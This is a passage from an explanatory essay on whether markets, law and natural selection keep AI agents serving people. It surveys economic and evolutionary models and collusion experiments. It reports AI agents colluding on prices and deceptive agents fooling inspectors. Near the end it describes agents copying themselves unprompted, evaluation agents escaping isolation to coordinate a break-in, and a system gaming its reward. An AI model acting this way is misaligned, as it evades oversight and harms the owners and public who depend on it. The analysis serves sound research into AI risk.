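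This argument requires less of the agents than Christiano's does. An agent that obeys the law would leave people's property alone even if it didn't care about its owner or was no longer under human control. But the argument relies far more on the law, which would have to protect owners who could no longer defend themselves or offer anything useful in return.

### Why would they include us?

The main objection to Hanson is that AI systems could keep property law for themselves and leave humans out of it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines two AI systems that agree not to touch each other's things. If humans can't put up much of a fight, neither system needs to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Robbing humans needn't make an AI look untrustworthy to other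 AIs either, just as nobody refuses to do business with a farmer because he takes eggs from his hens. The AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's minds, so they wouldn't have to judge trustworthiness by how each treats the weak.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership of an AI economy to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The people living there would predictably change those laws, though it is hard to say when or how.

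Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* gives a reason to think the weak might be safer than this suggests. In her account, law works because a very large group has committed to siding with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must secretly recruit a majority, and each person he approaches has good reason to report him. Even if the robbery succeeds, the robbers are left in a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities, so many of them have to fear being next. Because none of this relies on kindness, it could also hold among AI agents.

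Grace also describes when it would fail. If a sharp line divides the strong from the weak, everyone can guess which side everyone else will take, so there is less need for risky recruiting. The robbers can also treat the robbery as a special case that won't happen again. The line between humans and AI systems is very sharp, but an economy of loyal agents would blur it, because an agent that proposed seizing human property would be asking other agents to help rob their own owners. Hanson's law is therefore probably safer if many agents are loyal in Christiano's sense, although Hanson's argument doesn't require loyalty.

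*The case for AI property rights* (Assadi, 2026) argues that people are deterred from seizing others' property by the fear that theirs will be next. The property in Alaska, excluding federal property, is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could take it by amending the constitution or by force. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards, and the economy would suffer badly. A large gap in sophistication doesn't always lead to robbery either. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but his stock is still safe from it.

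Assadi's argument requires that AI advance gradually, so that no single system can overpower everyone else, and that AI systems remain imperfect at coordinating with one another. In January 2026 he put the chance of a runaway software explosion at 5–10%, a personal judgement based on data he admits are very noisy. He also offers the counterexample of Tasmania, where Europeans arriving around 1800 met people with far simpler technology and no authority the newcomers could negotiate with. The Europeans killed many of them, removed the survivors to a penal colony and took everything. Assadi infers that expropriation is more likely when a powerful society suddenly meets a weak one than when the two have grown up under the same laws.

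Assadi's remaining condition is that AI systems own property, so that they have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, also want AI systems to be able to own property, as well as make contracts and sue for harm. They argue that many small, profitable trades would then make peace the better strategy for both humans and AI systems. Assadi notes that their proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour, whereas his is meant to work even when human labour is worthless.

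But AI systems that owned property would compete with people for wealth as well as support the law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, warns that they could end up with all the capital even if nobody violated a human's property rights. This could happen because an AI system that needs no food or housing can behave like the owner in the table above who reinvests everything. Christiano's argument, by contrast, relies on the proceeds going to human owners. Letting AI systems own property might therefore make human property more secure, but it would also shrink people's share of the economy. People could still live very well on a small share, as Hanson expects, for as long as the law held.

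### What this view depends on

Christiano's argument needs the first three assumptions below, while Hanson's does not need the first. Both need the last three to show that people in general would be protected, and not only those who are already rich.

1. Agents stay loyal when nobody is checking. They hand over the proceeds when their owners ask, and they give unwelcome warnings without being asked.
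2. Owners and governments can act on the warnings. Loyal advice is of little use to a board that agrees with every word and still can't afford to slow down alone.
3. Serving people costs little compared with the returns on capital, including in the early years, when a small lead might be enough to take over.
4. Property stays secure after its owners have lost the ability to defend it. This is the assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares attack.
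5. Nearly everyone owns enough capital to live on, or receives a share from those who do.
6. What owners want is not too harmful to everyone else. In the two-firm example the agents were perfectly loyal and nobody's property rights were in doubt, and the town still got dirty water.

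## The case that the rules around the market decide the outcome

A charge on the dirty process could have saved the town's water in the two-firm example without any change to the agents. If the government charges a firm 5 for every dirty unit, to match the harm it does, each one costs the firm 13 instead of 8. A rival using the clean process then takes all its customers by selling at 10, so the undercutting that led both firms to pollute now stops them.

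People who hold the third view think competition generally pushes firms towards whatever pays best, and that the rules around the market largely determine what that is. How well those rules are enforced also matters, as the last row shows.

| Rule | Cost of a clean unit | Expected cost of a dirty unit | Process that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | Dirty |
| Charge of 5 per dirty unit, always collected | 10 | 13 | Clean |
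| Same charge, collected one time in ten | 10 | 8.50 | Dirty |

### What the welfare theorems promise

The first welfare theorem guarantees only efficiency, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. According to the second, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way. Neither theorem guarantees fairness. An economy in which a few owners have everything and everyone else starves can be efficient, because feeding the others would leave the owners with less.

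Even efficiency is guaranteed only if trades have no unpriced effects on other people, buyers and sellers know what they are trading, and no one is big enough to move prices alone. AI agents make all three conditions harder to meet.

AI systems can create spillovers that nobody has had to account for before. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. When watching someone took a lot of labour, governments watched only their most important targets. A law against mass surveillance would have been redundant then, but AI has made it cheap to watch everyone.

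The effect on information is mixed, since buyers whose agents research every purchase may still not know whether the agent itself favours certain sellers.

As for market power, economists have long explained the limits on firms' size partly by the difficulty of coordinating people. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all its others. They describe a model in which falling coordination costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few huge ones that operate across many industries.

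Agents could also help meet the conditions. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can resolve a spillover by bargaining if bargaining takes little enough time and money. The town could pay firms 3 for each clean unit, which would cut the cost of the clean process to 7 and leave the town 2 better off per unit. Thousands of residents would struggle to arrange this, but their agents might manage it. The law would still have to settle who has a right to the river. If the town does, it gets clean water without paying.

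More competition doesn't always help either. When several conditions fail at once, fixing one can make matters worse. For example, a polluting monopolist charges high prices and so sells less than competing firms would. Breaking it up lowers prices, which increases sales and therefore pollution.

### Institutions built for people

Hadfield and Koh argue that markets work well only because of a large body of law that people rarely notice, covering areas such as property, contracts and companies. People designed this law for people, and they even had to invent legal identity. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax people, and firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. AI agents have no equivalent system, so a seller cheated by one might never learn who owned it or whether it had cheated others.

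Existing rules don't transfer easily to AI agents. A law could make a registered person responsible for everything an agent does, but legal systems seldom hold people liable for acts they couldn't foresee or prevent, and vague instructions such as "make $1 million" lead to many such acts. Regulators also know too little about how AI models are made. They can test a car without seeing inside the factory, but they can't afford to build their own version of a leading AI model, and developers keep their training methods secret.

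Hadfield and Koh leave many questions open, including who should license agents and whether a broken contract should stay on an agent's record forever. Another is about bargaining, where a negotiator who is less eager to agree often gets better terms. Each owner therefore has a reason to choose a stubborn agent, but if they all do, deals that would have helped both sides may fall through.

They conclude that where the economy ends up is a design choice. Their survey makes a good case that important institutions are missing, but it gives much less reason to think people will build them in time or agree on their purpose.

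### Why social alignment is a political problem

An owner and an engineer can work on direct alignment by themselves, because the owner's wishes define success. Korinek and Balwit note that social alignment would be just as simple if society had a complete ranking of outcomes and ran the AI system itself. Arrow's result implies that such a ranking may not exist.

Suppose three equally large groups vote on whether to ban the dirty process, charge for it or allow it.

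- Residents downstream prefer a ban, then a charge, then allowing it.
- Factory workers want the charge to pay for local services, but would rather allow the process than lose their jobs to a ban.
- Shoppers want cheap goods, but would rather ban pollution than let firms pay to pollute.

A ban beats a charge, a charge beats allowing the process, and allowing it beats a ban, each by two groups to one. These votes give no consistent ranking that an engineer could build in as "what society wants." The result depends on the order of the votes, so someone needs the authority to set the procedure.

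Korinek and Balwit warn that a well-meaning developer who decides on everyone's behalf becomes a dictator as soon as their idea of what society wants is wrong. They expect larger groups to agree on less, so an agent may fit the norms of its company but not those of its country. People worldwide may still agree on some things, for instance that AI shouldn't displace all human labour unless people have enough to live on.

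### How far the comparison with corporations goes

Large companies offer some evidence of how well rules restrain powerful organizations that don't aim at human welfare. The post *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* describes a common view that corporations are already a kind of misaligned superintelligence, since they outperform individuals at many tasks and pursue profit. Liability, disclosure rules and regulation are meant to make harmful ways of earning profit too expensive.

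All of these can fail together. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) studied the chemical company DuPont, which used the toxic chemical PFOA to make Teflon and released it from 1951 to 2013. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA had reached local water supplies. They could have stopped using it or paid for fairly cheap measures to reduce the pollution, but they doubled production instead.

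Shapira and Zingales calculate that polluting was probably the best choice for DuPont's shareholders. Even executives who foresaw a $1 billion penalty could have found it worthwhile if they put the chance of punishment below 19%. DuPont began to pay significant penalties only 33 years later, and $1 billion paid in 2017 was worth about $100 million when discounted to 1984. Regulation failed partly because a 1976 law exempted many chemicals already in use. By the time the news came out, the executives responsible had died, retired or otherwise escaped blame.

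A single case can't show how often this happens, although Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because its reputation made it an unlikely offender. The case partly supports the third view, because quicker and surer penalties would have made polluting a bad investment. But DuPont had helped to shape the 1976 law, and if the strongest competitors write the rules, competition also shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

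AI agents may be harder to restrain than companies. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that an advanced AI could act before people had time to react, whereas a company thinks no faster than its staff. An AI could also expand by running more copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, while a growing company must hire people with interests of their own. The entry is about a single superintelligent system, so its points apply less to today's shopping agents.

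The law also restrains companies by threatening the people inside them. An executive may turn down a profitable crime because she could go to prison for it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that such threats would work on AI agents, which may not care about money or anything else a court can take away. Developers could give agents a financial interest, but then the agents would have a reason to put it ahead of their owners' interests. Many of the agents' failures also come from incompetence, which punishment does little to correct.

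This matters less while each agent has an owner, because the law can punish the owner, who can then retrain or replace the agent. Even an agent with no owner would need money and computing power to pursue its goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that this need could give people leverage over it.

### Three ways that groups of agents fail

DuPont did its damage alone. Other failures arise between agents, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report sorts them into three types.

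Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In one experiment, researchers trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. A shared convention would fix this, and according to the report, such problems should shrink as AI improves.

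The report defines conflict broadly, as any case where agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none. Critch's boards are in conflict by this definition, since they would all gain by slowing down together. The report also describes a test in which language-model agents shared fish stocks, pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

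Collusion is a form of cooperation that people don't want. German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, and the report cites research finding that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Better AI could make conflict and collusion worse, because both stem from the agents' goals rather than from a lack of skill. The remedies can also conflict. For example, a law that lets rival firms agree to slow down may make it easier for them to agree on higher prices.

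An experiment on collusion tests the third view fairly directly, because it changed the rules but kept the market the same. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had two language-model agents run firms that could each make two products. The agents could avoid competing by taking one product each. With no rules against this, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. In a third version, software monitored the market and responded to signs of collusion with a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, and severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

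The agents didn't have to disapprove of collusion for this to work. They were trying to make money, and collusion becomes unprofitable once the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment exceeds the gain. If collusion earns a firm 10 and the chance of punishment is one in four, any penalty above 40 makes it unprofitable.

However, the experiment's conditions favored the enforcement software, which had complete data on what the firms produced, could act without delay, and could not be lobbied. The software also punished the same pattern that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the agents might have learned to avoid that pattern without competing properly.

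### Can the rules keep up?

Legislatures often take years to pass a law, while developers can release a new agent within months. Korinek and Balwit accept that new abilities can catch society unprepared. Existing rules may also work less well as agents improve. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research finding that more capable agents often score higher on a badly specified goal while doing worse at what their designers wanted. A law that relies on a rough measure of harm has a similar weakness, so a loophole that hardly matters today could become damaging once agents are good at finding it.

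Defenders of the third view can reply that some rules don't need frequent updates. A law that makes owners pay for whatever harm their agents do needn't list the harms in advance. The law has also adapted to artificial bodies before. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recounts how nineteenth-century courts struggled to apply criminal intent to corporations, which have no inner life. The legal system eventually developed strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, and began to treat employees' combined knowledge as the company's own. Software can do some of the enforcement, as it did in the collusion experiment. People can also design the rules of agent markets before they grow large, as *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) recommends.

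General rules still depend on someone discovering the harm and proving who caused it. DuPont was already open to lawsuits, yet 33 years passed before it started paying heavily. A delay like that would weaken penalties far more in a fast-growing automated economy. At the 30% annual return from the earlier example, a firm could cover a $1 billion penalty due in 33 years by setting aside about $174,000 today. Shapira and Zingales propose redesigning the interest that courts add to damages for past harm. That would offset the effect of the delay if the interest rate kept up with the firm's returns in the meantime.

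## Whether selection among AI agents removes concern for people

When penalties are slow, selection has more time to change which agents are in the market. Suppose some AI agents share part of their output with people and grow by 10% a period, while others share nothing and grow by 20%. If the agents that share nothing start at 1% of the population, they reach half after about 53 periods and 99% after about 106.

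The change is easy to miss at first because the ratio between the two kinds of agent shifts by only about 9% a period. After 25 periods, the agents that share nothing make up only 8% of the population. With a smaller advantage, they would spread far more slowly. If they grew by 11% a period instead of 20%, they would need about 508 periods to reach half of the population.

People don't necessarily get poorer while this happens. Over the 53 periods, the agents that share also grow to more than 150 times their original number, and the amount they give people grows with them. People lose out if the agents compete for something in fixed supply, such as land or electricity, because one kind of agent can then grow only by displacing the other.

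The outcome also depends on whether anyone interferes. Nobody does in the example, but buyers could refuse the selfish agents, other agents could refuse to deal with them, or people could give extra help to the agents that share. Economists have modelled each of these responses.

### Whether prices can stop machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) starts from the fact that firms already use AI to train more AI. In its model, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, each machine's software sets how many copies of itself the machine makes before it makes anything for people. Firms divide a fixed supply of electricity among the machines.

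People are best off with a machine that makes exactly one copy, to replace itself, and uses the rest of its electricity to make goods. Sooner or later an error in the software produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy. If that machine gets as much electricity as the others, its descendants will crowd them out.

Market prices can keep machines that copy themselves too much from spreading if buyers know exactly what each machine's software does. When nobody will pay for such machines, a firm that owns one can't sell the copies. Running it at full power loses money, so the firm cuts its electricity and it stops making copies. This works even if the firm's managers don't care about anyone's welfare.

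If buyers can't tell the machines apart, all machines sell at the same price and the fast copiers win. Ely and Szentes think buyers would realistically get an imprecise reading of how many copies a machine made. Suppose readings can be off by up to 0.1 copies either way, and errors close to 0.1 are very rare. Buyers can be sure something is wrong only when a reading is above 1.1, because a normal machine's reading is never that high. Suppose they then destroy all of that machine's copies.

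| Copies the machine makes | Chance that buyers notice | Copies that survive on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 1.000 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |

Buyers catch the machine that makes 1.05 copies often enough to eliminate its line, but they hardly ever catch the one that makes 1.01. As the deviation shrinks, the chance of noticing it falls much faster than its advantage. Ely and Szentes prove that unless the readings are perfect, some deviation is always small enough to spread.

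In the only stable outcome, there are so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to make one copy, leaving none for people. A well-behaved machine introduced then would also have only enough power to copy itself once, so it couldn't spread either.

The proof shows where the economy ends up but not how fast it gets there. In the example above, the most successful deviant gains about 0.5% a generation and needs about 930 generations to grow from 1% of the machines to half. If the readings were ten times more accurate, it would need about 92,000 generations. Better monitoring can't prevent the takeover in this model, but could delay it so long that other changes would matter more.

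The proof also depends on the largest errors being vanishingly rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, then 5% of the time buyers would notice the machine that makes 1.01 copies, and that would erase its advantage. And nobody in the model can rewrite a machine's software, whereas developers routinely retrain their systems.

### Whether agents can police one another

Ely and Szentes leave people in charge of buying machines and supplying power. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) removes people from every decision after the start and asks whether the agents could make one another keep sharing.

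The test is a simulated economy of 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna makes each farm's decisions, guided by a short list of principles called the farm's constitution. In each round, a farm chooses a seed and meets a random partner that grows the other crop. Each reads the other's constitution and decides whether to trade. If both agree, they make beer, and each farm decides how to split its share between giving to people and investing in expansion.

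Forty farms then close, and the farms that invested the most have the best chance of winning the vacant places, which they fill with copies of their own constitutions. The agents also revise their constitutions after every round to record what they have learned. Each farm also has a one-in-four chance that the model will rewrite one of its principles from scratch, based only on the latest round.

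All the farms start with a promise to give people at least half their beer, but Chassang tried four different rules about trade:

- **Simple altruism:** trade with anyone.
- **First-order enforcement:** refuse partners that don't promise people at least 40%.
- **Recursive enforcement:** also refuse partners that aren't equally strict about their own partners, including by having this same rule.
- **Pragmatic enforcement:** apply all these restrictions only while people are getting more than 40% of the beer on average. Below that, trade with any farm that gives people something. Farms with this rule also cut their own giving to 30% when a partner doesn't promise to share.

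Chassang ran each version ten times for 100 rounds.

| Rule | Share of beer that went to people | Beer that went to people | Total beer | Meetings that led to a trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruism | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| First-order enforcement | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcement | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

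Sharing declined under all four rules. It fell quickly under simple altruism, more slowly under first-order enforcement, and more slowly still under recursive enforcement, until selfish farms became established and it dropped steeply. By the last 20 rounds, people were getting about 6% of the beer under these three rules. Average sharing under simple altruism was the same as if farms had given half their beer for 18 rounds and 6% afterwards. The equivalent is about 36 rounds for first-order enforcement and 47 for recursive enforcement, although the actual declines were more gradual. Pragmatic enforcement kept sharing higher throughout than the other two enforcement rules did.

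As in the opening example, simple altruism fails because everyone still trades with a farm that keeps all its beer, and that farm can invest twice as much as one that gives half away.

First-order enforcement punishes farms for not sharing, but not for trading with farms that don't share. So a farm can drop its trade restrictions, keep giving people half its beer, and lose nothing. Once enough farms do this, selfish farms have trading partners again. Adding a rule against trading with lenient farms leaves the same problem, because a farm can drop that rule too without losing anything.

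Recursive enforcement closes this gap, because a farm that weakens any part of the rule loses its partners. Chassang proves that recursive enforcement can repel any small group of invaders. But suppose two-thirds of farms enforce the rule and give people half their beer, the other third are selfish, and each kind trades only with its own. The enforcers find partners twice as often but invest half as much, so the two kinds grow equally fast. If bad luck pushes the selfish farms above a third, they take over, and the enforcers would need more than two-thirds of the farms to recover. In a population of ten, if farms rarely change type and changes are equally likely in both directions, the enforcers would prevail only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

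The pragmatic rule is designed to survive these setbacks. In Chassang's mathematical version, pragmatic farms stop giving and trade with anyone when they are in the minority, so selfish farms can't outgrow them. They return to sharing and enforcing once they have a large enough majority. With only these two types and very rare mutations, pragmatic farms dominate at least half the time. The version with language models did less well, and Chassang suspects this is because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it. Late in the runs, many constitutions still mentioned people, but the promises had become weaker or conditional, or had been replaced by notes about seeds.

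A practical drawback of the pragmatic rule is that a pragmatic agent in the minority behaves just like a selfish one, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether it has suspended its commitment or abandoned it.

The game helps the enforcers by letting them read their partners' constitutions and by making it impossible for any farm to make beer alone. A real company might refuse to reveal its agents' instructions, and one big enough to grow both crops wouldn't need partners. On the other hand, people in the game own nothing, buy nothing and can't replace a farm's agent, so the results are weak evidence about a market where people have those powers.

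### When helping people pays

AI systems still need people for some things, including repairs. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show how this dependence could make serving people an advantage. They model competing "lineages", each consisting of all the running copies of one family of AI models. A copy either spends a fraction *c* of its resources serving people or spends everything making more copies. Copies in a lineage share software and data centres, so one fault can stop them all at once. People then decide which to restart.

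A lineage gains no advantage from making people better off in general, because rival lineages benefit just as much when people are richer and better at maintaining computers. It gains an advantage only if people direct their help to the copies that served them. Lo and Zhao write *s* for the chance that people help a copy that served them, and 1 − *s* for the chance that they help one that didn't. The difference between the two is the targeting coefficient, *r* = 2*s* − 1.

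People can also reward copies when nothing has gone wrong. If the reward is worth a fraction *B* of a copy's normal earnings, a copy that serves people receives *rB* more on average than one that doesn't, and pays *c* for it. Selection favours lineages whose copies all serve people when *rB* is at least *c*. If serving people costs 10%, the reward has to be at least this large:

| How often people judge correctly (*s*) | Targeting coefficient (*r*) | Smallest sufficient reward (*B*) |
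|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 50% |
| 50% | 0 | No reward is enough |

Even if people offer only repairs, some service to them can survive as insurance. Suppose shared faults strike in 2% of generations, people always judge correctly, and no lineage can restart itself. A lineage whose copies all ignored people would die out at the first fault. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 20% of its copies serving people, which is the chance of a fault divided by the fraction of growth a copy loses by serving them. If people judge correctly less than about 86% of the time, the share of copies serving them drops to zero.

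AI agents that can repair themselves no longer need people's repairs as insurance. With the same numbers, selection eliminates all service to people once a lineage can repair itself about a fifth as well as people can, even if people's judgement is perfect. Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology, because people must spread a limited amount of repair work over more copies.

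Free-riding weakens people's incentive to judge AI agents. Judging takes effort, but people who don't do it can still benefit from the good behaviour it encourages. In the model, people who judge agents have fewer descendants, and if everyone benefits equally, the practice dies out. That decline is too slow to matter much, since Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 generations of AI pass in one human generation, but customers face the same incentive every day. A shopper who spends an evening checking whether her agent harmed anyone does all the work and gets little of the benefit. A publicly funded inspector could do the checking instead, although the model doesn't include such institutions.

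AI agents might also continue to serve people, but too little. In one set of simulations, about a third of AI activity had to serve people for the human population to keep growing as AI spread. Whether this happened depended on chance. People secured lasting growth within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs that differed only in the timing of faults.

### How far the models can settle the question

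Models like these can disprove the general claims that competition always weeds out AI that neglects people and that selection always favours neglect. In Ely and Szentes's model, prices fail to weed out such AI when buyers' information is slightly imperfect. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favours full service when targeted rewards cover the cost.

Which case is closer to the real economy depends on how much serving people costs, how well buyers judge agents and how often related systems fail together. Nobody has measured these factors. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

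The models give no reliable timetable either. Sharing collapsed within 100 rounds in Chassang's simulation, but Chassang set high rates of closure and rewriting to reduce computation. When Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after human control ends, AI populations typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to come close to their long-run behaviour. They count a generation as one cycle of training and release, lasting three months to a year, so even 600 generations would take at least 150 years. If agents could revise themselves every day, 600 generations might take less than two years.

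### The comparison with domesticated animals

The effect of selection on people also depends on who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection that Hendrycks relied on, but they deny that this will make AI selfish. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet many breeds are meek because breeders stop aggressive dogs from reproducing. Similarly, developers and customers decide which AI systems to copy, and they generally do not want systems that disobey them.

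Fierce competition needn't remove AI agents' concern for people. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records and partly because of regulation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection makes AI submissive, and that the danger lies in systems that flatter their users and confirm their unrealistic beliefs.

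The airline example is less reassuring for people who aren't customers. Passengers choose safe airlines because they are on the plane, but customers have much less reason to avoid an agent that pollutes someone else's river. Domestication should therefore improve loyalty more than social alignment. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have bred fighting dogs and could select military AI for how well it kills.

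Breeders can also select only for what they can observe. Lo and Zhao give an example in which serving people reduces an agent's growth by 10%, while pretending to serve them reduces it by 15% and always fools the inspectors. The inspectors also misjudge 10% of the other agents. If the penalty for neglecting people is a 30% cut in growth, agents that serve people do best. If the penalty is a 90% cut, the pretenders do best, because honest agents lose more growth through wrongful punishment than they gain by not pretending.

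In reply to worries about deception, Boudry and Friederich argue that it can't explain where an agent's selfishness came from, because an agent must already be selfish to hide its selfishness. Natural selection could explain it only if agents became slightly more selfish with each generation and their designers did nothing effective about it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. But Ely and Szentes describe almost exactly this process. Their machines spread because each deviation is too small for buyers to notice, and no machine has to intend to deceive anyone. Lo and Zhao's pretenders also spread without a plan, because they pass inspection more often.

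### How domestication could end

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, draws a similar distinction. In "breeder" scenarios, people control reproduction and decide which traits to favour, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without them. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry welcomes the paper but thinks ecosystem scenarios are further off than it suggests.

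Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also think that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers have generally bred animals for traits that don't affect human control over them. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no harder to keep in a field. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it get around their control.

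Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people increasingly have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. A system that fails disastrously once in a million tasks has a 99.9% chance of passing a thousand tests.

For unguided evolution to begin, agents would have to make copies that nobody approved, using computing power that their former owners couldn't cut off. The copies would also have to differ in ways that they passed on, and some would have to survive people's attempts to delete them. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which the systems broke into computers to do so. The researchers acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this behaviour, but argue that the behaviour makes a transition to unguided evolution possible. Because the harm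 could be irreversible, they want regulation before anyone knows how close the danger is.

Behaviour can also spread between agents that don't copy themselves. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an incident during an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents, each supposed to work in isolation, found a system they could all reach and used it as a message board. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chassang notes that the official reports don't describe any agent copying itself in full. But later agents adopted an earlier one's mistaken belief about how the evaluators would score the task, and one of them organised hundreds of others. Some agents refused to join in. People hadn't chosen which ideas would spread, though they still controlled which models existed.

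Domestication might also end without any agent escaping. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, at least at first, which AI systems get the computing power to produce successors. Firms might later delegate that decision to their agents too, because the agents make it faster. Boudry and Friederich think that intelligent machines would plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection. That may be right, but the machines' plans needn't include people's welfare.

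There is therefore probably no sharp line between breeding and unguided evolution. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Operators could begin by recording how many new copies a person approved, who pays for the computing power they use, and whether anyone can still find and delete them all.

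## Whether owners can keep their agents working for them

Owners have trouble keeping agents working for them when they can't watch the work, much as breeders can select only for what they can observe. Economists studied this as the principal-agent problem long before AI agents existed.

Suppose a woman who lives abroad owns an orchard and hires a manager to run it. A good harvest is worth 100 and a bad one 40. Hard work raises the chance of a good harvest from 40% to 80%, but the manager dislikes it as much as losing 10. The owner sees the harvest but not the work, and a bad harvest may be due only to bad weather.

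A fixed wage gives the manager no reason to work hard, so the owner adds a bonus for a good harvest. Hard work raises the manager's chance of getting the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 25 to be worth the effort.

| | Average harvest | Manager's average extra pay | Left for the owner, before the fixed wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can see the work and pays for it | 88 | 10 | 78 |
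| She can't see it and offers a bonus of 25 | 88 | 20 | 68 |
| She can't see it and offers no bonus | 64 | 0 | 64 |

With the bonus, the manager earns 10 more than his effort costs him. Economists call this surplus an agency rent. Competition for the job doesn't easily remove it. Another applicant might offer to work for a bonus of 20, but hard work would raise his average pay by only 8, which is too little to make the effort worthwhile. Applicants with enough money could eliminate the rent by bidding to pay the owner for the job.

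An AI agent doesn't need a bonus to make up for hard work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that people have goals of their own and need a reason to put someone else's first, whereas designers choose an AI system's goal. In principle, the agent and its owner therefore want the same thing from the start, but in practice training rewards whatever the designers managed to specify. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. An agent and an owner with different goals are in a similar position to the manager and the woman with the orchard.

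Owners have less influence than designers over whether an agent keeps working for its owner, since most owners buy an agent that someone else has trained. They can write better instructions, check the agent's work or choose a different agent, but they can't fix a bad goal by offering the agent more money.

### Do smarter agents cost their owners more?

Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) argues that Christiano's account of institutions losing control of capable AI systems doesn't fit what economists know about agents. Hanson finds it plausible that when people do twice as much through agents, they lose about twice as much to agency problems. An orchard twice the size would leave the owner 136 instead of 68, and the manager's rent would rise from 10 to 20, so she would lose more but still be much better off. Hanson thought Christiano could be right only if the losses grew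 so much faster than the gains that better agents made people worse off.

Hanson knew of nothing in the economics literature showing that intelligence by itself makes agents harder to manage. Economists usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and their models still produce fairly small rents. They have found that agents are harder to manage when more of what they do is hidden, when luck has a large effect on results, when no one else could do the job, or when agents can easily coordinate with one another. Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old who needs people to manage a fortune, and doubts that the child would be better off choosing from less capable candidates.

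This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone makes an agent costly. It is less convincing against Christiano, who doesn't think his scenario requires unusually large rents. Agents could earn ordinary rents, accumulate them, and later use their wealth for their own ends. Models of agency measure how much the orchard's manager earns, but not whether he uses his earnings to buy up the valley over thirty years. Hanson mentions that AI systems could come to own most capital, but treats this as a different worry.

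The models also tend to assume that the owner knows every option her agent has. The bonus of 25 works because the manager can only work hard or slack. If he could also secretly sell the land, and she had never thought of this, the bonus wouldn't protect her. A more capable agent is likely to find more options that its owner hasn't thought of, and a model that leaves out these options can't be used to show that they are harmless. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts. So does the story of the twelve-year-old, whose fortune is safer if a judge would punish a manager for stealing it.

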